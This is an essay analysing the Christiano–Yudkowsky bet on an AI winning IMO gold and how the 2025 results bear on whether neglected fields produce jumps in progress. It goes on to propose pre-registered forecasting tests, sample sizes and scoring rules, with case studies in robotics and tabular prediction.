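Yudkowsky got his estimate of 16 per cent by doubling the figure on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Christiano raised his estimate from 4 to 8 per cent without any news about AI. He had competed in 2008 and remembered gold usually requiring five solved problems, but the old papers showed that four had sufficed more often than he thought.

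Christiano set out the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022. An AI built before the contest had to reach gold in one of the four years, within the contest's time limits. He and Yudkowsky were staking credibility, not money. A bronze or silver medal would not count for either of them, because Christiano thought those results were much more likely.

He also wrote that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from about 30 per cent to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the slow, smooth improvement of larger models. But he said he would learn little from it about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since investment in theorem proving had been low.

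That last remark is a neglect excuse, but the usual charge of relabelling doesn't apply because Christiano made it more than three years before the gold. The remark also meant that if every AI had failed through 2025, he could not have claimed the result as support for smooth progress in crowded fields.

### Silver, then gold

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28, one point short of gold. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, graded the answers. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

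One more point would not have settled the bet. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. AlphaProof solved an algebra problem that only five contestants solved, but Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem selected one of the two combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arrangement. AlphaProof solved neither of those.

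A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems and scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's answers by the same criteria as the students'. DeepMind's model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. OpenAI arranged its own grading. In an announcement that appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that three former medallists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. OpenAI's model had two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access.

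Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano had commented on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, to explain how he would judge it. He would give no partial credit. The company had to fix its system before seeing the problems and submit a single proof for each. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

Both results seem to meet these terms, and DeepMind's does not rely on the company's own marking, because the coordinators checked the answers. They did not check how the system had produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, refused to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. He pointed out that extra time, teamwork or quietly dropping bad attempts could let students who might not reliably win bronze win gold reliably.

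The dates had caused some confusion, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. A gold in July met both conditions. According to a later, second-hand comment on Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky's own verdict is harder to trace.

Neither company solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem and the hardest by Christiano's rule. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls the outcome of the bet less than clear cut because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. But he had also given a separate probability for gold, and Yudkowsky's was more accurate.

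### How much is a gold medal worth?

Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16 per cent chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8 per cent, so the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, while someone who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by about 1.1 to one, since he gave that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky gave it 84.

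The shift is small because both men thought a gold unlikely. Christiano would have looked much worse if Yudkowsky had said 80 per cent. A forecaster who gave an event twice the probability his rival did is favoured by only a factor of two when it happens. Five independent wins like this would have favoured Yudkowsky by 32 to one, and Christiano said he wished they had a bigger portfolio of bets.

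Even two to one probably overstates the evidence about whose theory of AI is right. Neither man had worked on theorem proving, and each had thought about the question for a few hours at most. Christiano at first wrote that a win should double the weight given to Yudkowsky, but he moved this to a footnote after a commenter suggested an increase of more like 5 per cent. If half the gap between 8 and 16 per cent came from guesses about olympiad problems that had nothing to do with takeoff, the two theories would imply 10 and 14 per cent, and the gold would favour Yudkowsky's by only 1.4 to one.

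Christiano's numbers imply a 4 to 8 per cent chance of what actually happened, a gold without solving Problem 6, the hardest problem. Yudkowsky never said how much of his 16 per cent was for that outcome and how much was for systems that could solve everything. If 12 points were for such systems, only 4 were left for the actual outcome, and the result would not favour him at all. If all 16 were for a gold without Problem 6, it would favour him by at least two to one.

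Christiano planned to raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent if an AI won gold. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is about as large a change as the bet implied. To be consistent, he also had to lower his probability slightly if no AI won gold. With an 8 per cent chance of gold, it should have fallen to about 28 per cent.

### How much effort went in?

In 2021 Christiano said theorem proving had little investment and no good benchmarks. He guessed that about two orders of magnitude of easy gains were available before it caught up with the rest of language modelling. He also said he would become much more confident in his pessimism if spending rose from $1 million to $1 billion and AI still didn't get fairly close to a gold medal. These round numbers didn't come from a survey, but they show how large a surge he had in mind.

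Some people wanted an AI to win IMO gold even when little effort was going into it. An investor interviewing OpenAI's team for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* remembered that the slides of OpenAI's 2021 pitch included an IMO gold.

In 2024 DeepMind credited 19 people with leading or making key contributions to AlphaProof, and another eight with doing so for AlphaGeometry 2. Its 2025 announcement lists 37 leaders and key contributors, and 50 experts who supplied data and evaluations. At $150,000 each, the 37 would cost about $5.6 million a year. If computing cost ten times as much as their wages, the project would have spent about $60 million a year. That is 60 times Christiano's $1 million, well below the thousandfold rise he had named.

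OpenAI's figures are much harder to interpret. According to Sequoia Capital, its olympiad team was three people working for two months. Their wages would come to $75,000. But one of the three, Noam Brown, said that the result depended on years of research and engineering by many others. His colleague Jerry Tworek said that the company had done very little work specific to the olympiad and had just kept training general models. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research compute that year, 120,000 times the team's wages. Olympiad mathematics at OpenAI was either one of the most neglected tasks in AI or one of the most crowded, depending on how much of that spending is counted.

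### What did Christiano get wrong?

The gold does not show that the neglect explanation failed, because the bet was about when AI would reach gold, not whether it would get there in a jump. An AI could reach gold by 2025 in one jump or through fast but steady progress. AI systems scored 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and two scores are too few to establish a trend, let alone a departure from one.

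Forecasts give some idea of when the surprise came. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the median predicted date for an AI gold medal each July, which was 2043 in 2021, 2029 in 2022, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Forecasters made by far their largest revision between 2021 and 2022, long before any AI had reached silver. The gold still surprised people somewhat, since a market on the bet stood at only about 40 per cent just beforehand.

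Progress looks more abrupt if we count only general language models writing proofs in ordinary language. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) says that no model did well at first on the American olympiad in March 2025. In May Google announced that Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from that olympiad, and two months later it reached gold at the IMO. Epoch AI plays this down, having argued in March that available models needed only minor improvements to solve many such problems. But the example shows that a defender of the neglect explanation could still choose between a gradual history and a sudden one by changing what counts as the field.

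If there was a jump, it doesn't contradict the rate claim, because Christiano had classed theorem proving as neglected in advance. It counts more against the AI forecast, because OpenAI and DeepMind both used general language models, which belong to the crowded part of AI where he expects smooth progress. But no company pulled far ahead, which fits his picture of a crowded industry. OpenAI and DeepMind reached the same score in the same contest, whereas DeepMind had been roughly five years ahead of its nearest competitor at Go. Harmonic, a much smaller company, solved the same five problems with a formal prover, according to Epoch AI. However, problem 6 was so much harder than problem 5 that only a very large lead would have shown in the scores.

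He may instead have misjudged how much effort laboratories would make. He had tried to set aside what he knew about their plans, so his 8 per cent had to include the chance that nobody would try very hard. Suppose he thought a serious attempt was 50 per cent likely, and gave gold a 15 per cent chance with one and a 1 per cent chance without, which makes 8 per cent overall. Knowing that OpenAI and DeepMind would both make serious attempts would then have raised his forecast only to 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, a mistake about effort could explain the whole gap between his forecast and Yudkowsky's, and the gold would still have been a surprise.

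He also said in 2021 that, given a somewhat serious effort and modest progress in deep learning, he would not be surprised if programs solved 20 to 40 per cent of olympiad problems. DeepMind made a serious effort, and its programs solved 67 per cent in 2024, though with days of computing, and 83 per cent in 2025. Since his forecast already assumed the effort, he mostly misjudged how hard the problems would be for machines, or how fast the general methods would improve.

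Several people with relevant experience had told him that the problems might be easier than he thought. One commenter on his 2022 post had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputedly harder than the IMO. The commenter argued that a dedicated geometry solver was probably already possible, and that a specialised system might score 35 on the 2015 paper while making no progress on the hard combinatorics problem. In 2025 an AI did score 35 without solving that year's hard combinatorics problem, but it was a general language model rather than a collection of specialised solvers.

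Christiano had half expected a specialised system to succeed. He thought a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in a year when 28 points were enough for gold, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. He was right about hard combinatorics in both years, but language models won gold in a year when it took 35 points.

The AI systems were lucky with the 2025 paper. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". A normal IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 he rated five problems at 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the other at 50. Easier problems also help the students, so the gold threshold rose to 35. But on a normal paper, a system that could solve every easy and medium problem and no hard one would score 28, which was one point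 short of gold in 2024. Christiano wrote in 2022 that one of the four contests still to come would probably suit machines, and that this chance made up most of his 8 per cent.

Difficulty therefore explains his error better than effort does, though a single contest can't separate the difficulty of the problems from the pace of general AI research. Wei's forecasts suggest people underestimated the pace. In 2021 he predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of much easier competition problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. When he joined OpenAI, he still considered a gold in 2025 really unlikely.

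Christiano explained his error before the 2025 contest. He thought his first estimates were a classic case of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and that this bias and a wish to be consistent had probably kept his final number too low. But he did not think these were the main cause, because public progress in mathematical AI had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He did not say that the earlier models had been small or that the field had had little money.

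## Which predictions would test the explanation?

The olympiad bet came with probabilities and an agreed way to settle it, but it covered a single event and was not about whether AI would reach gold in a jump. Testing the neglect explanation requires many predictions, each recorded before the outcome with a probability and a rule for deciding who was right. It also requires measurements of effort that nobody can revise later.

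### Before the test starts

The people running the test should publish six things before it begins:

1. The list of fields, and which work belongs to each.
2. The measure of effort, and the thresholds for calling a field neglected or crowded.
3. The performance metric, and who will measure it.
4. The rule for extending the past trend.
5. The gain that counts as a jump, and the period in which it has to happen.
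6. A probability of a jump in each field, from a defender of the explanation and from a critic.

The list of fields should be chosen without regard to jumps, for example by drawing at random from a catalogue of benchmarks. Each field should be a task that people already want done, as Christiano suggested, so that a new method can't be counted as a field of its own. Researchers might call a field neglected if spending on it was below $1 million in the past year and crowded if it was above $10 million. Leaving out the fields in between would keep small errors in the accounts from changing a field's label.

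People can easily disagree about which metric to use. AI Impacts lists eight possible metrics for cotton gins, including how much cotton users clean in a day, what it costs and how many workers get hurt. A new gin might show a jump on one metric and ordinary progress on the rest. Percentages are also a problem because they stop at 100, and counting failures avoids this. A fall from 50 failures to 15 is a little over threefold, and a later fall from 15 to 5 would be threefold again.

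A test needs a mechanical rule for calculating the trend. AI Impacts calculates the average rate between the first and last points in a stretch of the record, but its researchers chose the stretch and the shape of the curve by judgement. For protein structure prediction, choosing a different stretch changed the estimated size of AlphaFold 2's jump from less than a year of progress to 52 years. A test could always use the previous five years and an exponential curve. This would fit some fields badly, but that matters little if it happens equally often in neglected and crowded fields.

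AI Impacts' formula subtracts the time that has passed when it calculates a jump, and this rule is worth keeping. If a field stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress all at once, the formula gives a jump of zero. Neglected fields may go years without publishing a result, and the rule stops these gaps from looking like jumps.

Whether a case meets the threshold also depends on the period measured. Go reached the ten-year threshold only when we counted two years of DeepMind's versions together, so the rule has to specify whether several releases by one team count as one event.

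### Four predictions

Suppose the list contains 75 neglected fields and 75 crowded ones. Using the invented rates from earlier, the defender gives each neglected field a 20 per cent chance of jumping and each crowded one 5 per cent. The critic thinks neglect is irrelevant, so gives every field the average, 12.5 per cent.

The simplest prediction is that jumps will cluster in the fields listed as neglected. The defender expects about 15 jumps there and about four in the crowded fields. If there are 19 jumps in all, 13 or more in neglected fields would favour the explanation, and 12 or fewer would count against it. A split of ten to nine would count against it by about 50 to one.

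A defender should also predict that crowded fields will rarely jump without a surge in effort. If the 5 per cent figure is right, the chance that eight or more of the 75 will jump is only about 3 per cent. That many jumps would be good evidence against the figure, even if neglected fields jumped even more often. A surge has to be defined in advance, say as a tenfold rise in effort within two years, and the rise has to be on record before the jump, since success attracts money.

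If the explanation is right, neglected fields that receive a surge of effort should improve more than similar fields that don't. A donor could test this by choosing 40 neglected fields, picking 20 at random, and multiplying the effort in those tenfold for two years. This would cost $360 million if each field spends $1 million a year, so the donor might prefer fields that spend $100,000. If the 20 selected fields improved no more than the others, defenders could hardly keep attributing jumps to a past lack of effort. Random selection would also address Kosoy's worry about reverse causation, because how easy a field was to improve wouldn't affect whether it got the money.

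The donor should compare total improvement instead of counting jumps. With the low returns Erdil and colleagues found in Stockfish, a tenfold surge lasting two years would add just under three years of progress, well short of a ten-year jump.

The neglect explanation predicts that jumps within a single field will shrink as effort grows. Researchers should measure a jump by its share of the field's total progress, because its size in years shrinks whenever the field speeds up. In the power-law model with an exponent of 1.5, ten times as many improvements would cut the largest step's share roughly in half. The prediction would fail if fields grew tenfold and their largest steps still had the same share after the surge ended.

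A defender of the neglect explanation could be right about all four predictions and still be wrong about AI, if a few large discoveries account for an unusually large share of the progress left to make in AI.

### How many fields?

A standard comparison of two percentages accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and aims for an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is. The number of fields needed in each group is then:

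n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95)]² ÷ (0.20 − 0.05)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The square roots measure how much the counts vary by luck. The first applies if all fields share the average rate of 12.5 per cent, and the second if the two groups differ. The bracket comes to about 1.30, and squaring it gives 1.69, which divided by 0.0225 is 75. A correction for the small number of jumps raises this to about 88.

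The answer depends heavily on the rates:

| Neglected fields that jump | Crowded fields that jump | Fields needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 75 |
| 17% | 5% | 105 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 3% | 0.3% | 350 |

The 17 per cent row shows the result if a fifth of the fields on the neglected list are really crowded and jump at the crowded rate. The last row uses the rates per decade from the power-law model, for fields that differ a hundredfold in how many improvements they make. AI Impacts took several years to study 38 trends, so even 150 fields would be a big project.

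A smaller study can still shift opinion. With 20 fields in each group, the defender expects four jumps in neglected fields and one in a crowded field. That result would favour the explanation by only about three to one and would not be statistically significant. Two jumps in neglected fields and three in crowded ones would count against it by between seven and eight to one. Researchers can combine independent studies of this size by multiplying their ratios, as long as disappointing results are published too.

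The lottery needs fewer fields because every field contributes a measurement, whether or not it jumps. If a surge adds as much progress as the typical spread between fields (one standard deviation), about 16 fields in each group would be enough. If it adds half as much, the number rises to 63. These figures assume gains roughly follow a bell curve. If the distribution has heavy tails, one enormous gain could distort the average, so comparing the fields' ranks by improvement would be safer.

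### AI Impacts' condition

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* comes close to making an advance prediction. AI Impacts wrote it before finishing its survey of past technologies, and saw no convincing reason to think a large jump around AGI was more likely than the very low base rate for technology in general. It considered the argument that AlphaZero had been a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, but had not checked whether this was true or whether anybody had been trying to improve that ability.

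But they said they would think further jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress had included at least one substantial jump in a metric that had been "a focus of some prior effort". Their estimate might rise by more than the new base rate implied, because such a jump would also suggest that the popular expectation of sudden AI progress was well founded, even though they had found no good argument for it.

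Someone who accepted this condition could not attribute a jump to neglect merely because the field had been small. The condition requires only "some" effort, and the fourteen Go programs on Grace's list would probably meet it, as would the dozens of groups working on protein structure.

But too much of this prediction is undefined for anyone to settle a bet with it. The researchers did not say how many people or how much money counts as "some effort", or how long before the jump people had to be working. They defined "substantial" jumps in their methodology as those of ten years or more, but a jump's size in years depends on a trend chosen by judgement. They also did not say how far their estimate would rise, and they doubted that one jump among many areas of steady progress should raise it much.

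AlphaFold 2 may already have met the condition, depending on which years are used to calculate the trend. A usable version might be: "If a metric that at least 50 people have worked on for three years gets ten years ahead of its trend over the previous decade, we will raise our probability of a jump around AGI from 10 to 15 per cent." People could dispute all of these numbers, but they could do so before the result is known.

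### Simple tasks for robot arms

Robotic manipulation, using robot arms to pick things up and move them, would have been a good candidate for an advance prediction in 2024. Funding was already surging. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), the investment firm F-Prime expected funding for general-purpose robotics to rise from $2 billion in 2024 to $5 billion in 2025. F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026) puts venture funding for all robotics at $20.4 billion in 2025, up from $8.5 billion in 2023. Prosus Ventures (2026) counts $55 billion by August 2026, but its figure is worldwide, while F-Prime covers only America, Europe and Israel, so the figures don't form a single trend.

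The field had attracted plenty of money but looked neglected when measured by compute. Epoch AI found that in mid-2025 the largest manipulation models used about 1 per cent as much training compute as the largest models in other areas of AI, and even that figure includes the training of the language and image models inside them. The largest training run aimed specifically at robots used about a five-thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a leading general model of the time. Epoch AI blamed a shortage of robot data and limits in hardware, since many of the laboratories involved could easily have afforded more chips. It thought progress could speed up if those constraints eased.

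*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, found that performance rose predictably as training data became larger and more varied, which is a reason to forecast smooth progress. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026) suggested that general-purpose models might bypass this scaling of training data and break the trend.

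Three months later, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, reported that general-purpose models could control robot arms better than models built for the purpose. On RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time with their software. The best vision-language-action model, a type of model trained on robot demonstrations, managed 49.2 per cent. With a real arm, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, while two specialised models succeeded in 49 and 30. (The team, at Apple, chose the twelve real tasks itself. It also let its own system recover from controller errors that ended the other systems' trials.)

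The August essay now looks perceptive, but nobody can score it as a prediction because it gave no probability, date or size for the break in trend. It also described a need for far more real-world robot data as a serious possibility, so it would have looked just as sensible if the Apple result had gone the other way.

Measuring the size of the jump also requires a dated series of earlier records on the same benchmark. Bagherieh and colleagues list two other systems based on GPT-6 Astra that had reached 57.1 and 74.8 per cent. The final improvement, over the better of these, was therefore about 11 points, much less than the gap between general and specialised models.

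Scores also depend heavily on the control software. One of those other systems scored 25.3 per cent with Opus 5.5 on a quarter of the tasks, whereas Apple's software scored 82.8 per cent with the same model on all of them. In Anthropic's own tests, newer models controlling robots directly finished between 0 and 5.5 per cent of full tasks. A forecaster would have to say whether the record covers any combination of model and software or only a fixed one.

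It is too late to use RoboLab-120 for an advance prediction, because Bagherieh and colleagues' best system already succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time once they excluded tasks affected by faults in the benchmark. An advance prediction about speed is still possible. Their system took an average of 280 seconds to complete a real task, including 211 seconds of waiting for the model to reason, while the specialised models took 44 and 62 seconds when they succeeded.

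### Connecting cables

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on concrete tasks in February 2026. Warehouse picking was already in commercial use, but connecting the cables inside a desktop computer still had "significant limits in lab", and assembling unfamiliar IKEA furniture was at an early research stage. No robot had attempted the full cabling task. The nearest results were on easier versions. For example, one system inserted four kinds of rigid connector successfully every time but took 27 seconds for each.

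Cable connection would make a good candidate, but it has no trend yet. AI Impacts treats a metric's first rise above zero separately, since any gain from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress. Somebody would have to run the same test at least twice before using the formula, and would also have to count the people and money going into the task, which Rivière and Denain did not do. Testing is also slow. According to *X2Real* (2026), a trial on a real robot often needs people to set up the scene, reset it, watch for accidents and judge the result.

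A general-purpose model might be the first to connect the cables reliably. Whoever registers the prediction should therefore record both the effort aimed at the task and general spending on AI, and say in advance which one will be used to decide whether the task counts as neglected.

### Prediction from tables

A bank might use a table of past customers to predict which new ones will fail to repay a loan. For decades the usual tool was gradient-boosted trees, which combine many simple decision rules. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, says that foundation models, which first learn from huge numbers of other tables, have now replaced trees as the strongest method on standard benchmarks. It lists five competing models that other teams had released within a year.

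A forecast registered in 2026 would have been too late, because *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) had already reported in November 2025 that its model beat a wide range of existing methods on small tables. The company's next major version, in May 2026, raised the maximum supported table size from 100,000 rows to a million.

There are signs that no company can now get far ahead of the others. *TabPFN-3* (2026) claimed a lead of more than 200 Elo points over any other company's model on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. A lead of that size means winning about three comparisons in four. By September the best version of TabPFN-3.5 was winning only 57 per cent of its comparisons with the nearest rival. The two figures come from different calculations, but we would expect a lead to shrink as a field becomes crowded. The shrinking lead would be better evidence if somebody had predicted it and if there were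 a public record of the field's spending before the change.

TabPFN-3.5 still trails carefully tuned conventional neural networks on the largest datasets and on those where a model has to predict later events from earlier ones. A forecaster could register a prediction about these datasets, though according to the report the gap has already narrowed a lot.

Whoever judges such a prediction should be independent of the companies whose models are being tested. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of how general these models are, discloses that its authors include maintainers of TabArena and people affiliated with Prior Labs. These affiliations do not make the scores wrong, but they do mean the study lacks the independence that a test of the neglect explanation should have.

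| Field | Effort | Performance | Use as an advance prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks for robot arms | Crowded by money, low in compute | 85.6% on RoboLab-120 | Too late for success rate, open for speed |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Not yet counted | Full task never attempted as of February 2026 | Open once there are two results |
| Prediction from tables | Five rival models in a year, no count of spending | Foundation models lead on standard tables | Too late for standard tables, open for the largest |

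### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, counting a jump as 1 and no jump as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a field a 20 per cent chance of jumping scores 0.64 if it jumps and 0.04 if it doesn't. If she believes 20 per cent, she expects to score 0.16 on average. Announcing 5 per cent instead would raise that to about 0.18, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes.

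The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has the same property. If the defender and the critic both use it, the difference between their total scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the results. That ratio measures how strongly the results favour one of them, so this score is the natural choice for comparing two explanations.

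Either way, the difference in scores will be small. If the defender is exactly right about the rates of 20 and 5 per cent, her Brier score over equal numbers of neglected and crowded fields will average about 0.104, against about 0.109 for a critic who always forecasts 12.5 per cent. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulated a perfect forecaster against a noisy one and found that even with 100 questions, the difference between them could be statistically significant less than half the time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also gives about 100 as the number of questions needed to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

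Metaculus or a prediction market could handle much of the administration, since these platforms date each forecast, fix the wording of the question and specify how it will be resolved. They can also host conditional questions, such as whether robots will connect cables twice as fast by 2029 if spending on the task rises tenfold by 2028. If spending rises by less than that, the question is void.

Conditional questions spare forecasters the hard task of predicting investment. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a failed forecast about human-shaped robots and describes the mistake as "being right about the product and wrong about the capital". Investment in these robots roughly doubled in 2025, from $1.4 billion to about $3 billion. But most neglected fields will not receive a surge of investment, so most of the questions will never be scored.

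### What stays hard

If a company works on a task in secret, researchers' record of effort can be wrong from the day they write it. If they correct the labels after a jump, they are relabelling tasks with the result already known. They could keep the original labels for the main result and publish a corrected version beside it. Secret projects that fail would still be missing, and these are essential to the comparison between fields with and without a surge of effort. Laboratories could give an auditor a sealed, dated list of the tasks they are starting on, to be opened several years later, but they would need an incentive to do so.

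General-purpose models create a statistical problem as well as a labelling problem. With Apple's software, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2 per cent of RoboLab-120 trials and Opus 5.5 in 82.8 per cent, although neither had any training on the tasks. If a new model makes similar gains in thirty fields in the same month, those gains aren't thirty independent results. With a correlation of only 0.05 between the outcomes in different fields, 75 fields provide about as much information about the rate of jumps as 16 independent ones. Comparing neglected with crowded fields removes some of the shared effect, because a general model can raise performance in both, but this doesn't work if the model helps neglected fields more. Researchers could count each model release as one event, but they would then need many releases.

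Forecasts can also attract money. If a respected platform gives a neglected field a 40 per cent chance of a jump, a rich company may decide to try for one, and its effort may produce the jump. This is more likely with the neglect explanation than with most theories, because investors could use it to choose fields where a surge of effort should pay off. To avoid this, the researchers could publish only a digital fingerprint of their list and reveal the fields when the test ended. The fingerprint would prove that they had not changed the list. But the public could not bet on the fields during the test, or point out that somebody was already working hard on one of them.
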